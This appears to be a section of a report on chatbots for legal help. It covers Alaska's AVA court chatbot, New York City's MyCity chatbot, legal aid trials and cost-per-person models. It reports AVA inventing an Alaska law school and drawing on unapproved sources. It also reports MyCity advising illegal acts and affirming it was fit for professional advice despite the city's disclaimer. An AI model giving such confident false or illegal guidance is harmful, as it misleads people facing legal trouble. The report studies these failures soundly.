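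Limiting a chatbot to approved sources doesn't always stop it from making things up. When testers asked AVA where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of an Alaska law school, but the state has no law school. AVA was supposed to use only the court's pages, but it drew on other information with every model the team tried, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026). Testers also disliked its condolences because grieving people had already heard enough of them, so the team removed most of them.

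### Which answers a person should check

A check inside a service costs much less than hiring a lawyer for one review, because the checker sees the same kind of document all day. Suppose a legal aid lawyer costs the organisation $60 an hour and takes 15 minutes to check a borrower's draft answer to a lawsuit. The $15 check is worth making on a $2,400 debt if it lowers the chance of losing that sum by more than

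$15 ÷ $2,400 ≈ 0.6 percentage points

For a private lawyer who charges $350, the figure is nearly 15 points. A service for debt suits should therefore have a person read every answer before the borrower files it. The service can leave its reply to a question like "Which floor is the clerk's office on?" unchecked, because a mistake there wastes only a few minutes.

People who check a model's work also make mistakes. In the Los Angeles experiment, wrong suggestions from a chatbot led caseworkers to give wrong answers to questions they would normally have got right. It may help if the lawyer works out the deadline from the summons before looking at the draft.

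The service has to rely on testing and sampling to check answers that nobody reads before they are sent. *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025) recommends checking a regular sample of conversations, with more attention to the risky ones, and using software to compare answers with the source documents. Alaska's team wrote 91 test questions about probate, such as which form transfers a dead relative's car. Grading the answers by hand took too long, so the team cut the list to 16.

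That is a small test. A chatbot that got 17% of questions wrong would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 16:

0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05

A chatbot that got 3% of answers wrong would be about as unlikely to get a perfect score on 91 questions. Alaska's shorter list was a harder test because it included questions that were complicated or that AVA had failed. But according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, the developer had used the answers to the original 91 questions to improve the chatbot, so a good score on them is weaker evidence of how it would do on new ones. A service should set aside some test questions that its developers never see.

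The court planned AVA as a three-month project but took more than fifteen months to release it, in January 2026. Stacey Marz, who runs the state's court administration, had hoped it could do the work of the court's helpline staff, but gave up that goal because some of its answers were still inaccurate or incomplete.

### Handing a case to a lawyer

The service should decide in advance which facts will move a case from the model to a lawyer. In debt suits, these might be an existing judgment, a hearing within a week, a counterclaim, or a client who seems not to understand the questions. The lawyer should receive the documents and a dated summary so that the client doesn't have to start again.

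A lawyer must also be free to take the case. Taquidir's handover worked because Young rang a set of barristers' chambers for names and she could choose one. Legal aid organisations already turn away about half of the eligible people who ask for help, so a button marked "talk to a lawyer" may lead only to a waiting list.

Stanford Law School's *New Tech-Powered Ways to Get People Legal Help* sketches a clinic in which software hands every case to a lawyer. Over two or three days, the software interviews the client by text or phone, collects documents and court records, and drafts the answer. The lawyer then spends 20 minutes on each client, instead of the two hours that drafting from scratch took. By the essay's estimate, such a clinic would serve 50 to 100 people in the time it now takes to serve ten. Ten clients at two hours each take 20 hours of lawyers' time, which would cover 60 clients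 at 20 minutes each. The estimate is therefore possible only if hardly anyone needs longer than 20 minutes. The organisations in the essay's examples and their results are fictional.

### Giving the model to legal aid staff

Legal aid organisations can also keep their usual service and give the model to their own staff. LawSites' *Legal aid organizations embrace AI at twice the rate of other lawyers* (2025) describes a survey by Everlaw, which sells software to lawyers, in which 74% of legal aid organisations already used AI. In another survey, 37% of the wider profession used generative AI. Everlaw's figure covers any AI, so the gap is probably smaller.

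In the main field trial, *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) surveyed 202 legal aid professionals, then gave 91 people access to generative AI tools for a month. At the end, 90% reported being more productive, but only a quarter described the gain as medium to high, according to Law360's *Study sees promise for gen AI tools in closing justice gap*. These self-reports don't show whether anyone served more clients. The study also produced a hundred examples of useful tasks, with prompts and results, that another organisation could copy.

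The controlled trials timed the work but used law students. Choi and colleagues found that GPT-4 saved fast and slow students about the same amount of time and that, where it improved the quality of the work, the weakest students gained most, which matters for a clinic that depends on volunteers. The later trial tested two newer tools on 127 students, one that searches legal sources and one that reasons at length, and AI improved the work on most tasks, according to Werner (2025), in *Study Shows Legal AI Tools Can Improve Work Quality, Speed*.

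A drafting project at the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino in California shows where the time might go. Its lawyers can spend two to three hours on a letter that follows a standard format. With a model's draft they would need perhaps 15 minutes to review and edit it, and the team estimated a saving of 1.5 to 2.5 hours per client, according to Stanford Law School. That is a forecast, and letters are only part of the job. If they fill a fifth of a lawyer's week and the model cuts that time by 80%, the lawyer saves 16% of the week, which is enough for about 19% more clients:

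1 ÷ (1 − 0.16) ≈ 1.19

This may be why Chien and Kim expect only marginal gains from tools for lawyers. They see more potential in tools that lawyers design and oversee but clients use directly, perhaps with a voluntary seal of approval for the good ones. No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how many more people a legal aid office served after it adopted a model.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

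New York's city government launched a chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and drew on more than 2,000 pages of the city's business website.

In March 2024, reporters from two news outlets, The Markup and THE CITY, asked New York City's MyCity chatbot ordinary questions. It replied that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three are illegal in New York, apart from rare exceptions for vouchers. According to a copy of the first article in the AI Incident Database, the chatbot also told landlords they could lock out a tenant and charge any rent they liked. A shop owner who followed the answer about tips would have illegally taken money from the staff.

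Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. The city posted a notice telling people not to use the chatbot's answers as legal or professional advice. But when The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes (*Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, 2024). The city later improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would accept. In March 2025, the city extended the chatbot to general city services.

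The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the city's chatbot was still unreliable in its third year. The chatbot first replied that it had no information on a question about business waste, then answered the same question in detail. It gave no useful reply to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but answered a better-worded version, so people with weak English probably got worse service. In one report, the city listed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, of which it had failed to answer 23.

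The city claimed more than 95% accuracy, dividing by the number of exchanges the system recorded. When the auditors divided by the number of questions people asked, the rate for August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7%. The city and the auditors also disagreed about how satisfied users were. Of the 70 people who rated an answer that summer, 50 (71%) gave it a thumbs down. The city preferred 2.25%, the share of all answers that drew a complaint. The 71% is probably too high because unhappy people are more likely to leave a rating, but the city counted everyone who said nothing as satisfied.

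In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and named it as an example of waste. He put its cost at about half a million dollars, though building its foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city had taken it down by February 4. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reported in July that city agencies still use AI for other tasks, such as matching a resident's photo of a problem to the right service request.

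The source pages were official, so the problems were how the model used them and a scope too wide for anyone to test properly. The city also responded to evidence of dangerous errors with a notice, while Alaska kept its chatbot from the public until staff thought it was good enough.

### Measuring what happens to people

Most services publish only their number of users. Courtroom5 reports more than 12,000. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Powered Tech Opens Potential for Affordable Legal Help* (2025) reports user numbers for two free tools for New York tenants. In August 2025, Roxanne, which helps with repairs, had about 5,000 users, and Depositron, which writes letters asking for deposits back, had about 500. These figures don't measure how many people won a case, got a repair or recovered a deposit.

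A service for people sued over debts could measure its results at little cost, because court records show whether each borrower filed an answer and whether the creditor won by default. If more people apply than it can serve, it could choose whom to help by lottery and compare their results with those of the people not chosen. Around 100 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a fall in default judgments from 70% to 50%.

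Tracking what happens to users conflicts somewhat with protecting their privacy. The Finnish prototype keeps no lasting user profiles and lets people delete their conversations at once. This suits users who are in trouble but makes it hard to learn what became of them. The service can ask permission to keep only a case number.

### The cost per person helped

The cost per person is roughly

(F ÷ N) + (h × w) + m

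where F is the yearly fixed cost of building, updating, testing, insurance and compliance, N is the number of people served in a year, h is the average staff time each person needs in hours, w is what an hour of that time costs, and m is the cost of running the model for one person.

Existing services pay very little in model fees. Under one setup, twenty questions to AVA cost about 11 cents. Beagle+, a chatbot on everyday legal problems from the People's Law School in British Columbia, never cost more than $75 a month in model fees, according to Runyon.

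Staff time costs much more. AVA's team had five or six people from the court, and Runyon reports that an initial project commonly takes about 30% of each person's time. Over fifteen months, that comes to roughly two years of one person's work. If we assume $100,000 a year for salary and benefits, that work would cost about $200,000, enough to pay for about 36 million questions to the model.

MyCity's chatbot received about 2,200 questions in July and August 2025. At that rate it would have answered about 31,000 in its 28 months, so its cost of $500,000 to $600,000 works out to $16 to $19 a question. Use in other months may have been quite different, but the cost per question would still be thousands of times the model fee for an AVA question.

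Suppose a legal aid service that helps borrowers answer debt suits spends $60,000 a year on building, updating and testing, and $20,000 a year on insurance and compliance. Its lawyer costs $60 an hour. The lawyer spends 15 minutes checking each borrower's answer to the suit, takes over one case in twenty, and spends six hours on each of those. Each borrower sends the model 40 questions.

| Cost per person | 500 people a year | 2,000 people | 20,000 people |
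|---|---|---|---|
| Building, updating and testing | $120 | $30 | $3 |
| Insurance and compliance | $40 | $10 | $1 |
| Checking every answer | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| Cases the lawyer takes over | $18 | $18 | $18 |
| Model use | $0.22 | $0.22 | $0.22 |
| Total | about $193 | about $73 | about $37 |

Fixed costs are the largest expense in a small service, and lawyers' time is the largest in a large one. A cheaper model would make almost no difference to either. A grant is therefore better spent on a lawyer to check answers, or on sharing one tool among several organisations, than on model fees.

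Insurance is the least certain cost. Premiums would rise with the number of customers, and full liability for mistakes could add $24 a person, as it would for the $20 tool. The check costs less than that, so it could pay for itself if it prevented most of those losses.

The service costs more per extra answer filed than per person served, because some borrowers would have filed on time without it. If four in ten would otherwise have missed the deadline, a service for 2,000 people pays about $183 for each extra answer.

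A low-cost service needs many customers to cover such costs. Sateesh Nori, the legal aid lawyer who founded Depositron, hopes it can support itself if enough of the 200,000 people who move in New York City each year pay a few dollars. At $3 each, it would take about 27,000 customers, or roughly one mover in eight, to cover the $80,000 of fixed costs in the example.
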